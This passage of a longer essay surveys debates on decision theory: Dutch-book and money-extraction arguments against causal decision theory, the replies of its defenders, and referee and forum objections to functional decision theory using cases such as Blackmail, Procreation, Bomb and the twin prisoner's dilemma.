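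Demski suggests letting the agent learn from bets that are cancelled if their condition isn't met. A bet on what taking both boxes would pay would then count only on days when the agent takes both, and on those days the agent would get $1. For the agent to get past the troll, the prices of these bets would also have to be unconstrained by a proof that crossing is bad. That means giving up the usual definition of conditional probability, in which the probability of A given B is the probability of A and B divided by the probability of B.

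In 2021, Demski thought the problem of counterfactuals was mostly settled, apart from the mathematics, but had not yet constructed an agent that meets all these conditions. The requirement that the two expectations agree in real situations comes from a separate argument, in which a bookmaker takes money from any agent whose expectations differ.

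## The betting argument against causal decision theory

Demski uses a Dutch book to argue that an agent's two expectations must agree. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee the agent a loss, even though it would accept each one. Philosophers also use Dutch books, and the related money pumps, to argue that rational agents must maximise expected utility. Demski had posted a first version of the argument about expectations by January 2019. In 2021 Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a separate argument for nearly the same conclusion in the journal *The Philosophical Quarterly*.

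### Betting against Death

Demski's example is Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory. *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) retells it. You bump into Death in the market at Damascus. Death looks surprised and mentions an appointment with you tomorrow. Death's appointment book, written weeks ahead, lists where each person will die, and it is never wrong. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Living is worth 100 to you and dying 0.

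Under EDT both options are worth 0, because wherever you go, Death will be there. Under CDT, staying is worth 100 times the probability that the book lists Aleppo. But as you incline towards staying, you gain evidence that the book lists Damascus, so fleeing starts to look better, and vice versa. Some defenders of CDT say that you should keep feeding this evidence back into your deliberation until it stops making a difference, which happens when you think you are equally likely to stay or flee. Each option then seems to be worth 50, although you still believe that the book is never wrong.

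In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski describes a bookmaker who offers two bets to an agent in this state. In the same act as staying or fleeing, the agent can buy a ticket that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if it survives. Using CDT, the agent puts its chance of survival at 50%, so it expects a net gain of 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 and buys the ticket. Immediately after the agent acts, and before it learns anything else, the bookmaker offers it 0.5 in exchange for a promise to pay 3 if it survives. With nothing left to decide, the agent now treats its own act as evidence, expects to die, and accepts. If it survives, the two payments of 3 cancel out, so it loses 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 whether it lives or dies.

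The agent can foresee this and will still buy the ticket, because the bookmaker makes the later offer to everyone, with or without a ticket. While deciding, the agent expects to lose 1 on average from that offer, since it gains 0.5 and has an even chance of paying 3. With a ticket, it would lose only 0.5.

Demski concluded that the same trick works wherever CDT and EDT value an act differently, and that any sound method of counterfactual reasoning must therefore agree with EDT's expectations. Demski called the post a short note and did not try to specify which decision problems the argument covers.

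### The cosmic ray

Diffractor, who later wrote the series on UDT1.01, objected by email and again in the comments. In Diffractor's example, an agent can take a left path, worth 0, or a right path, worth −10. It prefers the left, so if it ever goes right, the most likely reason is that a cosmic ray has hit it, which lowers its payoff by another 1,000. Going right is worth −10 under CDT and −1,010 under EDT.

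To exploit the difference as Demski described, the bookmaker must get the agent to go right. Diffractor considered a ticket that costs 1 and pays 12 if the agent goes right without having been hit. Going right with the ticket is worth −10 − 1 + 12 = 1, which beats going left. But going right is now the sensible choice, so it is no longer evidence of a cosmic ray. CDT and EDT agree again, so the bookmaker has nothing to exploit. Diffractor concluded that Demski had found a Dutch book for Death in Damascus, not for every case where CDT and EDT disagree.

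Demski replied that the bets should be too small to change what the agent does. Suppose the chance of a cosmic ray is one in a million, and the chance that the agent goes right as an experiment is one in a billion. Before the agent decides, the bookmaker offers to pay it 0.02 if it goes right and has been hit, in exchange for 0.01 if it goes right. The agent accepts, because if it goes right it has almost certainly been hit. While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers to pay it 0.001 if it goes right, in exchange for 0.02 if it goes right and has been hit. Under CDT, the agent considers a hit very unlikely whichever way it chooses to go, so it accepts again. If it then goes right, it loses 0.009 overall, whether or not it has been hit.

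Demski then noticed that an agent that goes left loses nothing, and tried again in the same comment:

- Before the decision, the agent pays one millionth of a unit for a ticket that pays 2 if it goes right and has been hit. The ticket is worth about two millionths.
- During the decision, the agent receives a tenth of a millionth for promising to pay 2 in the same circumstances. It is choosing to go left, and CDT treats that choice as ruling out going right, so the promise seems to cost nothing.

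The agent loses nine tenths of a millionth whatever happens. The amount is tiny, but a Dutch book needs only a certain loss.

Diffractor had responded to a draft that left out the assumption that the agent must give the act in question a probability above zero. Demski stated this assumption in the posted version. The less likely the act, the less money the bookmaker can extract, so CDT and EDT can differ about very unlikely acts at almost no cost.

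Demski also asked the forum for a proper theorem. *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?* (13 January 2019) asks what formal setting to use, which assumptions are necessary and where the argument fails. One user couldn't answer but suggested a game for a crowd of CDT agents. Each chooses "Sensible", which earns $1, or "Exceptional", which earns nothing. Those in the majority then lose $2 and those in the minority gain $2. Each agent acts as though it could escape the majority, but they all reason alike, so they tend to make the same choice and lose money. Nobody supplied the theorem Demski had asked for.

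### The revised argument

Demski developed a better version in late 2019 and posted it on 11 June 2020. A software bug apparently kept it off the front page, so another user reposted it in October. In this argument, "CDT" means any theory that evaluates acts by counterfactuals, including Yudkowsky's TDT. Let U be the agent's utility in some decision problem. For an act *a*, let cdt(*a*) be the agent's counterfactual expectation of U if it does *a*, and let edt(*a*) be its expectation of U conditional on doing *a*. Suppose cdt(*a*) and edt(*a*) differ, and P(*a*), the probability that the agent does *a*, is above zero.

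1. Before the agent decides, the bookmaker sells it a certificate for a price of 2*d*. If the agent does *a*, the certificate pays cdt(*a*) − U when cdt(*a*) is the larger of the two expectations, and U − cdt(*a*) when edt(*a*) is. (A negative payment means that the agent pays.) If the agent does anything else, the certificate is void.
2. The agent isn't choosing an act yet, so it uses its ordinary conditional probabilities. It values the certificate at P(*a*) × |cdt(*a*) − edt(*a*)|. This is more than zero, so it will buy if *d* is small enough.
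3. While the agent is deciding, the bookmaker offers to buy the certificate back for *d*. Each of the original acts now comes in two versions, one with the sale and one without.
4. When the agent considers *a*, it expects U to be cdt(*a*), so the certificate seems worth exactly 0. When it considers any other act, the certificate is void. Either way, it prefers to sell.
5. The agent has paid 2*d* and got back *d*, and it no longer has the certificate.

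In Death in Damascus, cdt(stay) is 50, edt(stay) is 0 and P(stay) is ½. The certificate pays 50 if you stay and die, and costs 50 if you stay and live. Beforehand it seems worth ½ × 50 = 25, so you would pay 20 for it. While deciding, you think staying gives you an even chance of living, so the certificate seems worthless and you would sell it back for 10.

This version answers Diffractor better than scaling down the bets did. The agent considers the certificate worthless when it chooses, so the certificate gives it no reason to change its act.

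Demski also discussed whether the bookmaker is cheating by knowing more than the agent. The bookmaker needs only cdt(*a*), edt(*a*) and P(*a*), which the agent also knows. The agent doesn't learn anything between buying and selling. If it did, it might rationally sell at a loss after some discoveries, but it still shouldn't buy something that it will want to sell at a loss whatever it discovers.

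A defender of CDT can reply that an agent knows what it will do. In Newcomb's problem, an agent certain to take both boxes gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so the argument doesn't apply to one-boxing. The bookmaker can't exploit two-boxing either, because CDT and EDT agree about what it yields. Demski accepted this defence but pointed out that it gives up CDT's usual treatment of Death in Damascus, in which the agent remains unsure what it will do.

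By now Demski no longer thought the argument favoured EDT, partly because an EDT agent can't cross the troll's bridge. Demski concluded only that counterfactual expectations should match conditional ones. This has a consequence Demski called unfortunate: if a predictor is good but knows less than the agent about what the agent will choose, a TDT agent must either take both boxes or be open to the Dutch book.

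### Objections in the comments

The commenter AlexMennen asked where the probabilities above zero come from. Suppose the agent picks a favourite act *b*, but has a small probability of doing each of the others by accident. It buys the certificate because it might do *a* by accident. When it decides, it chooses *b* and the sale. But the sale happens only if the agent does *b*, in which case the certificate is void anyway. If the agent does *a* by accident, it still has the certificate and collects on it, so it isn't certain to lose. Letting the agent decide in advance whether to sell if it has an accident doesn't help the bookmaker. The agent would keep the certificate, because cdt(*a*) describes what happens when it chooses *a*, not when it does *a* by accident.

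The agent might instead be unsure what it will do because it expects to learn something before deciding. Its expectations may have changed by the time the bookmaker offers to buy the certificate, and the certificate may no longer look worthless. If the certificate instead refers to the agent's later expectations, the agent won't buy it.

Demski conceded that the argument doesn't apply to an agent that knows its act, and that an agent's two expectations can therefore differ, though they rarely should. Demski answered the point about accidents by saying that CDT is a theory of what any agent ought to do, including one that explores at random. The exploring agent doesn't lose money, but CDT still recommends that it accept a losing set of bets. This weakens the argument, because losing money to a bookmaker is a practical problem for an agent, while bad advice about acts it won't deliberately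 choose matters only to people who expect the theory to cover those acts. Demski also thought that real agents seldom know in advance which act they will find best, because working it out takes time. The reply did not address expectations that change between the purchase and the decision.

Another commenter doubted that the bets are independent of the act. Buying the certificate might change how attractive the acts are, and so change their probabilities, and the agent might then not want to sell. The commenter thought the argument at most limits how far CDT and EDT can diverge. Demski agreed that the proof assumes independence, and suggested multiplying the payoffs by 0.001. Ordinary Dutch books make a similar assumption, and people can bet on an election in which they also vote. Demski also borrowed an example from philosophers, in which an imp sits on your shoulder and forms beliefs about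 what you will do. The laws of probability apply to the imp's beliefs, suggesting that they should apply to yours too. The commenter replied that the imp never has to choose an act, so the bookmaker never gets to buy the certificate back. Demski accepted this and admitted that the case for independence wasn't completely convincing, since different laws might govern beliefs about acts one can influence, though neither of them could say what those laws would be.

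### Two boxes for a dollar

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) begins with a problem involving a single decision. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both believe her prediction is 75% likely to be right. The buyer has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

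The box the buyer takes contains $3 only if the seller was wrong, so the buyer loses an average of $0.25 (0.25 × $3 − $1). EDT recommends keeping the dollar instead.

CDT recommends buying. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities, before choosing, that the seller predicted box 1 or box 2, and *p*₀ the probability that she predicted no purchase. These add up to 1. Box 1 is full unless she predicted box 1, so the probability that it is full is *p*₀ + *p*₂. For box 2 it is *p*₀ + *p*₁. These two probabilities sum to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one box has a probability of ½ or more of being full. Under CDT, this probability stays fixed whichever box the buyer takes, so the expected gain from buying that box is at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Once the buyer has paid, however, the buyer also believes, like the seller, that the chosen box is probably empty.

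The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. She knows that a CDT agent will buy one of the boxes, so she would be right half the time by guessing. If she is right 51% of the time, she can make a profit on average by putting between $2 and about $2.04 in the box instead of $3. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

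To turn an average loss into a certain one, the seller could let the buyer return the box for a small fee, but a buyer that expected to return it might not buy it. Demski's first version avoided this problem by making the later offer to everyone. Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra choice first. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, offers on Monday to cancel the sale for $0.20, and otherwise offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday the buyer treats its Tuesday choice like any other event and expects to lose $0.25, so it pays the $0.20, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Here too, the loss arises because CDT evaluates an act differently in advance than at the time of choice.

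The seller seems to have inside information, which would disqualify this as a Dutch book. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest having someone else make the prediction and fill the boxes, so the seller never looks inside.

They also consider how a defender of CDT might reply. A buyer with a coin might become unpredictable, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing it, and a seller who can see the toss could respond by emptying both boxes. A program whose code the seller has read can be unpredictable only if it has access to outside randomness. Changing CDT so that the buyer follows whatever plan it would have committed to in advance prevents the certain loss, but not the average loss in the one-choice version. They find it more promising to give the buyer several sets of probabilities and have it judge each option by the set that is worst for that option. Such a buyer refuses to buy either box but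 still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They consider the offer "a devastating counterexample" to ordinary CDT.

### Replies from defenders of CDT

Schwarz, the philosopher who refereed the paper on functional decision theory, denies that CDT recommends buying a box. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz says that Oesterheld and Conitzer have the buyer use the beliefs it held before it started deliberating. In the version of CDT Schwarz prefers, an act must look best at the time of choice. If the buyer leans towards box 1, box 2 looks better, and if it leans towards buying nothing, both boxes look full, so it should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and shouldn't pay on Monday. If she can, no choice is stable. In that case, Schwarz finds it intuitive that buying nothing is better than buying a box,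 but could also accept that there is no rational advice to give.

This reply avoids the charge that CDT recommends losing money, but it leaves a theory that may fail to recommend any action, so programmers could not easily build it into an agent that has to act. Demski's Damascus bets are aimed at an agent that has already reached 50% through deliberation, so Schwarz's point about initial beliefs doesn't rule them out.

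Schwarz had used a similar defence against an older argument by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, which Schwarz describes in *A dutch book against CDT?*. You may press a button. Pressing it costs you $1 if a predictor expected you to press it, and earns you $1 if she didn't. You can then bet that she was right, winning $0.50 if she was and losing $1.50 if she wasn't. If you press the button and take the bet, you lose $0.50 either way. If you initially think it more likely than not that she expected you to press, CDT seems to recommend pressing and then betting. Schwarz replies that you should keep deliberating until your choice is stable, and then prefer the best stable choice. Here, the best stable choice is to leave the button alone and take the bet, for an expected gain of $0.50. Schwarz concedes that a more permissive form of CDT, on which any stable choice will do, may allow the losing combination.

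Solomon defends CDT by appealing to risk, in response to a problem by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. In the problem, an agent can take an envelope holding $40 or one of two boxes. If a predictor expected the agent to take one box, she put $100 in the other. If she expected it to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. Ordinary CDT always prefers a box, because at least one seems worth $50 or more. Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* adds an earlier choice between facing this problem and taking a sure $35. A CDT agent takes the $35 because it expects that it would later choose a box and do badly, even though it could have had $40 by taking the envelope.

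Solomon's agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, for example by squaring its probability. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor expected the envelope and a 25% chance for each box, it values each box at $31.25 and takes the envelope. It would therefore turn down the $35 as well. Solomon doesn't insist that this kind of caution is rational. If it isn't, defenders of CDT can say that preferring the envelope is a mistake.

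Solomon doesn't discuss Oesterheld and Conitzer, who stipulate a risk-neutral buyer, but the same rule can be applied to their boxes. A box with an even chance of holding $3 would be worth −$1 + 0.25 × $3 = −$0.25, so a cautious buyer would decline. Caution prevents the purchase only while the buyer is unsure of declining. A buyer confident of declining will think a box is more than about 58% likely to be full, which is enough to make buying look good again. Solomon also accepts that caution makes no difference in Death in Damascus, where both options carry the same risk.

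Other philosophers question what such losses prove. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which a follower of EDT earns 42 on average and a follower of one form of CDT earns 127. The player sees a coin toss and says "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has predicted the player's strategy then guesses how the coin fell. The EDT player says "Down" after tails, which reveals the result to the demon. The CDT player always says "Up", so the demon has to guess at random, and a wrong guess after heads earns the player 400. Weatherson concludes that it shows little if followers of one theory earn more than followers of another in a particular problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already accepted that, for any theory, someone can invent a problem in which another theory does better. They object that a CDT player pays to play when declining would have lost nothing,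 which Weatherson's EDT player doesn't do.

Some readers who accept CDT also accept the losses. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, an older post on Schwarz's blog, defends CDT even though it describes a CDT agent, paired with a copy of itself, that chooses a box and a bet that together always lose $5. Korzukhin (2020), in *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, faults CDT for letting outcomes the agent knows are impossible affect the agent's decision. Soares and Fallenstein's two identical programs fail for the same reason.

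### Who credited whom

Demski's version is more general. It applies to any theory of counterfactuals, needs no predictor, and makes clear that the argument depends on the act having a probability above zero. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue only against CDT in its usual form, but they give a complete set of prices, so a defender of CDT can check the sums in a few minutes. Their offer also involves only one choice, which avoids disputes about when an agent may change its mind. Demski's readers had to work out what it means for an agent to be unsure of its own act, and they didn't agree.

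The arguments developed alongside each other. In his first post, Demski thanked Oesterheld for correspondence and mentioned that Oesterheld was working on similar ideas. Oesterheld pointed readers to his work with Conitzer in a comment. Demski thanked Oesterheld again in the revised version, along with Sam Eisenstat and Daniel Kokotajlo. When Oesterheld announced the published paper on the Alignment Forum, he credited Demski with some similar ideas and Stuart Armstrong with an almost identical scenario. In Armstrong's game, a player says "zero" or "one", loses 1 and plays again if a predictor guessed correctly, and wins 3 and stops if the predictor guessed wrong. A CDT player always expects to gain at least 1 from the next round, so it never chooses to leave. The journal paper thanks three other people and the anonymous referees. It cites Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein, but not Demski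 or Armstrong.

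## Functional decision theory before a referee and a forum

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal and objected to the theory. People have also argued about FDT on LessWrong for years. Of the six cases, this is the only one where the objections of both a referee and forum users are public.

### What FDT tells an agent to do

A CDT agent imagines a different physical act, while an FDT agent imagines a different output of its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a thing "subjunctively depends" on that function if it would change along with the output. Two calculators on opposite sides of the earth give matching answers because both depend on the same sum, though neither machine affects the other. If both are pink, that is a coincidence, and repainting one would not change the other.

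In symbols, an FDT agent picks the act *a* with the highest value of

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = *a*))

where P stands for the agent's probabilities, x for what it has observed, V for the utility it ends up with, and G for a graph of what depends on what. As in causal models, the "do" changes one point in the graph and whatever depends on it. Under CDT, that point is the act. Under FDT, it is the output of the formula itself.

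The theories also handle observations differently. A CDT agent discards the possibilities that an observation rules out, while an FDT agent uses the observation only to select which output to vary, such as its response to a full box or to an empty one. Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent, illustrates the difference. The predictor, still right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in box A. The agent now sees two full boxes.

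CDT and EDT both tell it to take everything, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT agent compares two possible responses to the sight of full boxes, knowing that it would take the $1,000 if it found box B empty:

- leave box A: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an FDT agent leaves the $1,000, even though it can see the million. (The paper misprints part of the second sum, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.) FDT agents therefore nearly always find box B full, while CDT and EDT agents nearly always find it empty.

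Yudkowsky and Soares know this looks strange, and compare it with a problem from Derek Parfit. A driver finds the agent dying in a desert and will take it to the city only if she predicts that it will pay her $1,000 once it is safe. Many people think the agent should pay, even though it is already safe and gains nothing by paying. The two problems have the same structure, so Yudkowsky and Soares put little trust in intuitions that favour paying the driver but taking both boxes.

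The formula needs the graph G, and nobody has a general method for drawing it. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### The referee's report

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz gives separate reasons for thinking the theory wrong and for not recommending the paper as it stood. Schwarz is rarely convinced by published papers, so disagreement was not a reason to reject this one. A paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. Schwarz thought this one did only the first. Schwarz had recommended major revisions, and thought after the rejection that a few more rounds of revision would probably have made the paper publishable. Schwarz also notes that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

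Schwarz complained that the paper says so little about logical counterfactuals, which require the agent to suppose something impossible. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. An FDT agent reasoning this way could conclude that if it took both boxes, box B would be empty, and also that it would hold a million, or anything else. Slepnev's proof-searching agent took the $5 because a false supposition can imply anything. Schwarz also asked what the agent should hold fixed. If supposing a different output in one problem also changes the theory's outputs in others, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

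Another complaint concerned a theorem. James Joyce had proved that an agent whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will maximise a form of expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the theorem applies to FDT as well as to CDT, but they give no proof, and Schwarz thought that FDT breaks two of the conditions:

- The agent's probabilities must stay coherent when it supposes something. An agent that supposes a false output is still certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that the output is false.
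- When the agent supposes an act, it must be certain that the act happens. Suppose that FDT says to refuse blackmailers. Then probably nobody blackmails the agent, so it never refuses anybody.

Schwarz also objected to the repeated claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals. Among agents who see two full boxes, those that follow CDT leave with $1,000 more than those that follow FDT. FDT does better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent gets to see full boxes, and Schwarz found no neutral reason in the paper for counting that way.

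Schwarz's remaining complaints are ones referees often make. The paper switches between what would happen if the agent took one box and what would happen if FDT recommended doing so. It misstates what EDT implies for an agent that is certain of its own choice. It also omits two similar theories, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier. (The public preprint does list a 1994 work by Gauthier among its forerunners, though Schwarz had in mind the book *Morals by Agreement*.) Careful rewriting could fix these problems but could not supply the missing account of impossible suppositions.

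Another paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), did get through peer review and appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*. A late draft describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's updateless decision theory, credits Gauthier and two other philosophers with related ideas, and acknowledges that FDT raises new conceptual problems. The abstract of the authors' own copy states that a full specification will need "a non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals and algorithmic similarity". Acknowledging this gap was evidently enough for the journal. The claims about rival theories also became milder. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced the preprint, states that EDT and CDT face "fatal counterexamples", but the journal's abstract omits the word "fatal".

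### Blackmail and Procreation

Schwarz's objections to the theory itself rest on two invented cases. In Blackmail, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She predicts who will pay extremely well, but not perfectly, and you are certain never to face a similar situation again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and nothing you can do now will change that. Schwarz adds that neither side can prove its judgement right from neutral premises.

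A LessWrong user called dxu replied that you may be a hypothetical version of the victim who exists only in the blackmailer's prediction, and that refusing makes this likely. Schwarz was sure that he was real and that no choice could change this. The reply has some force if the blackmailer predicts by running a conscious simulation, since you might be that simulation. But if she is merely a good judge of character, there is no simulated victim you could be, and dxu has only restated FDT's rule.

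In 2022 a commenter on the blog, James, made the better point that an FDT agent does pay if the blackmailer makes enough mistakes. Say exposure would cost you $100,000, and she blackmails a refuser by mistake with probability *e*. As a policy, paying costs about $1 and refusing costs $100,000 × *e* on average, so an FDT agent refuses only when *e* is below about one in 100,000. Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on her error rate, but pointed out that an FDT agent still refuses if the blackmailer is reliable enough. He is right, so his case survives, though it needs a more accurate blackmailer than most readers would imagine.

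In Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, there is a good chance that he would not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. So FDT tells him to have the child. Suppose that a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 60 and non-existence 0, and that he puts the chance that his father's choice depended on FDT's advice at 50%. Having the child is then worth 60, and not having it is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50. A CDT agent in his position would not have the child and would have a better life.

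Several readers called this story impossible, because the father would need an FDT-following father of his own, and so on forever. Schwarz answered that the man needs only a reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. The regress can also end, because the line could begin with an ancestor who was wrong about his own father. Another reader thought the comparison unfair because a CDT agent's existence doesn't depend on its choice, so the two agents face different options. But the man exists whichever theory he follows, and he knows it. Only someone who already accepts FDT's reasoning would say that his existence is at stake. At least one defender of FDT accepted that the man should have the child.

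Schwarz doubted that anyone needs a new theory to get agents that resist blackmail. An engineer could build a CDT agent with enough pride to prefer ruin to paying, or enough sympathy to cooperate with its twin. James objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategy for reaching them. Schwarz admitted that such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thought the situation almost never arises in worlds like ours.

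Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, later added a case called Newcomb's Revenge. It uses the usual boxes, but the demon puts the million in the opaque one only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so those who would one-box in the original leave with $1,000 and those who would two-box leave with $1,001,000. Defenders of FDT tend to call such problems unfair, a charge that CDT's defenders also make against Newcomb's original.

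### Bomb

The best-known counterexample to FDT comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, who posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) on LessWrong. In his example, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and you will burn slowly to death if you take it. Right is empty, but taking it costs you $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted Right, and otherwise put nothing there. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She wrote you a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

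CDT and EDT tell you to pay the $100. FDT tells you to take Left. It reasons that if your algorithm outputs Left in this situation, the simulation almost certainly did too, so there was no bomb:

- output Right: lose $100
- output Left: burn to death with a probability of 10⁻²⁴, and otherwise lose nothing

By this reckoning Right is better only if burning to death is at least 10²⁴ times as bad as losing $100.

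MacAskill draws on a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent that is certain what situation it is in, and certain what each act would yield, should take the act that yields most. You can see the bomb, so you should take Right. (To anyone who thinks that a good reasoner is never completely certain, MacAskill answers that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.)

Many commenters replied that the principle is too strong. The rescued traveller in Parfit's problem is certain of being safe in the city, so Guaranteed Payoffs forbids paying the driver. Vaniver, who worked at MIRI, gave an example much like counterfactual mugging. You stand to lose $1 or win $2 on a fair coin toss. An agent that obeys the principle never pays, so it never wins anything, while one that pays when it loses averages $0.50 per toss. These cases show that following the principle can leave an agent worse off,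 but they don't refute MacAskill, who can say that not paying is the right act even though it is better to be someone who pays.

Demski, who had commented on a draft, directly defended taking Left. Demski held that a decision problem should come with a definite procedure for getting agents into it, and that agents should be judged by how they fare under the whole procedure. In Bomb, agents that would take Left nearly always find it empty and save $100. On this view, an agent that complains about the bomb is like a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in their favour, lost, and now calls the bet foolish. Vaniver compared MacAskill's criticism to mocking the passengers on a crashed plane for having boarded it. Both comparisons leave out that the agent in Bomb can still save its life for $100, whereas the gambler and the passengers can no longer change their minds. Demski would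 have to answer that in nearly every other case the bomb is there because the agent is willing to back out. That is true, but it doesn't help an agent who is already looking at the bomb.

MacAskill thought that judging by prior expectations would have absurd results in other cases. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tried both and preferred hummus, would have to keep choosing avocado. Demski answered this example by pointing out that the standard applies to policies, and that "eat whichever I turn out to like" beats "always eat avocado" by anyone's prior.

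Another commenter suspected that the bomb was distorting people's judgement. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, whatever their decision theory. If a $1,000 fine replaces the bomb and the error rate is 1%, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $100. Taking Left then looks much less mad. It still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, so the change weakens the intuition against it but not the argument from that principle.

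The most interesting reply came from a defender of UDT, who asked what the simulated you sees. If it sees no bomb, then seeing one tells you that you are the real person and that the predictor has made a mistake, and UDT itself says to take Right. If it sees a bomb, you can't tell which of the two you are. Someone who cares only about themselves should then take Right, since a simulation that ends as soon as it chooses has nothing to lose, while the real person burns if they take Left. UDT can't give this answer, because nothing in its utility function marks which person is "me". The commenter concluded that this version of Bomb counts against UDT, and presumably FDT, as a theory for humans, but not for AI systems, since nobody has reason to build those with such selfish values. When someone objected that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before looking, the commenter agreed,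 but couldn't say what was wrong with replying that no such commitment had been made.

### Predictors that don't run the agent's algorithm

MacAskill's other arguments concern the missing graph. A predictor need not simulate anyone. She might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or by how you acted in the past. Or she might have painted the transparent box your favourite colour. None of these methods involves your algorithm, so FDT seems to count her success as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Yet the appeal of taking one box, which motivated FDT, never seemed to depend on how she makes her prediction.

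Several readers answered that two-boxing is right if the predictor goes by nationality, because an English person who takes one box is still English and still gets no million. EDT also recommends two-boxing if you know your nationality, since your choice then gives you no further evidence about the box. The example is therefore weaker than it looks. The predictor who knows your past choices is harder to dismiss, because those choices came from something like your present way of deciding, and FDT doesn't specify how alike the two must be. MacAskill calls the theory "a promissory note" for this reason. Demski replied that CDT also needs someone to supply a graph, and that a robot playing against an exact copy of itself might more easily learn that it controls the copy than that the two are causally separate. But FDT leaves more unexplained, since Yudkowsky and Soares themselves acknowledge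 that Judea Pearl has shown how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, and that nobody has done the same for their wider kind of dependence.

MacAskill also imagines a physical process, such as the smoking lesion, that becomes slightly more like a predictor at each step of a long series. At some step FDT must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and it seems implausible that so small a change should matter so much. Commenters replied that every theory that maximises something has such switches, just as a small rise in one hotel's price can lead you to book another. This is a good answer if dependence comes in degrees, because the two options are then nearly equal in value where the advice changes. But if a process either runs the agent's algorithm or doesn't, the value of each option jumps at that point, and MacAskill's objection holds. Yudkowsky and Soares say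 that an imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it, but they don't say by how much.

There may not even be a plain fact about which algorithm a machine runs. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign where an ordinary one shows a minus. If people there read the sign as Europeans do, the calculator computes something different from an ordinary one. If they use a minus sign to mark positive numbers, the same machine computes exactly what an ordinary one does. One commenter answered that two programs need only match under some translation, as when you say "one box" and your simulation says "une boîte". That resolves the calculator case but makes another of MacAskill's worries worse. With enough freedom in the translation, part of the US economy might match your algorithm too, and under FDT you would have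 to weigh what your choice "does" to it. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must not allow this, and called the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

### Twins that aren't quite identical

The problem arises even in the twin prisoner's dilemma, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to introduce their theory. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, a 2022 forum post, starts from the fact that no real agent can carry out FDT's calculations exactly. Each agent has to approximate them, and two agents will hardly ever do so in precisely the same way, so they run different algorithms. Changing the output of one agent's algorithm then doesn't change the output of the other's, so both defect.

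Levinstein and Soares had said that an FDT agent cooperates with someone who runs "a close approximation" of its algorithm. The post reports finding no explanation of why a close approximation should suffice. It proposes keeping UDT's policies but replacing the "do" in the formula with ordinary conditional probability, as in EDT. Two similar agents can then cooperate because each one's choice is evidence about the other's.

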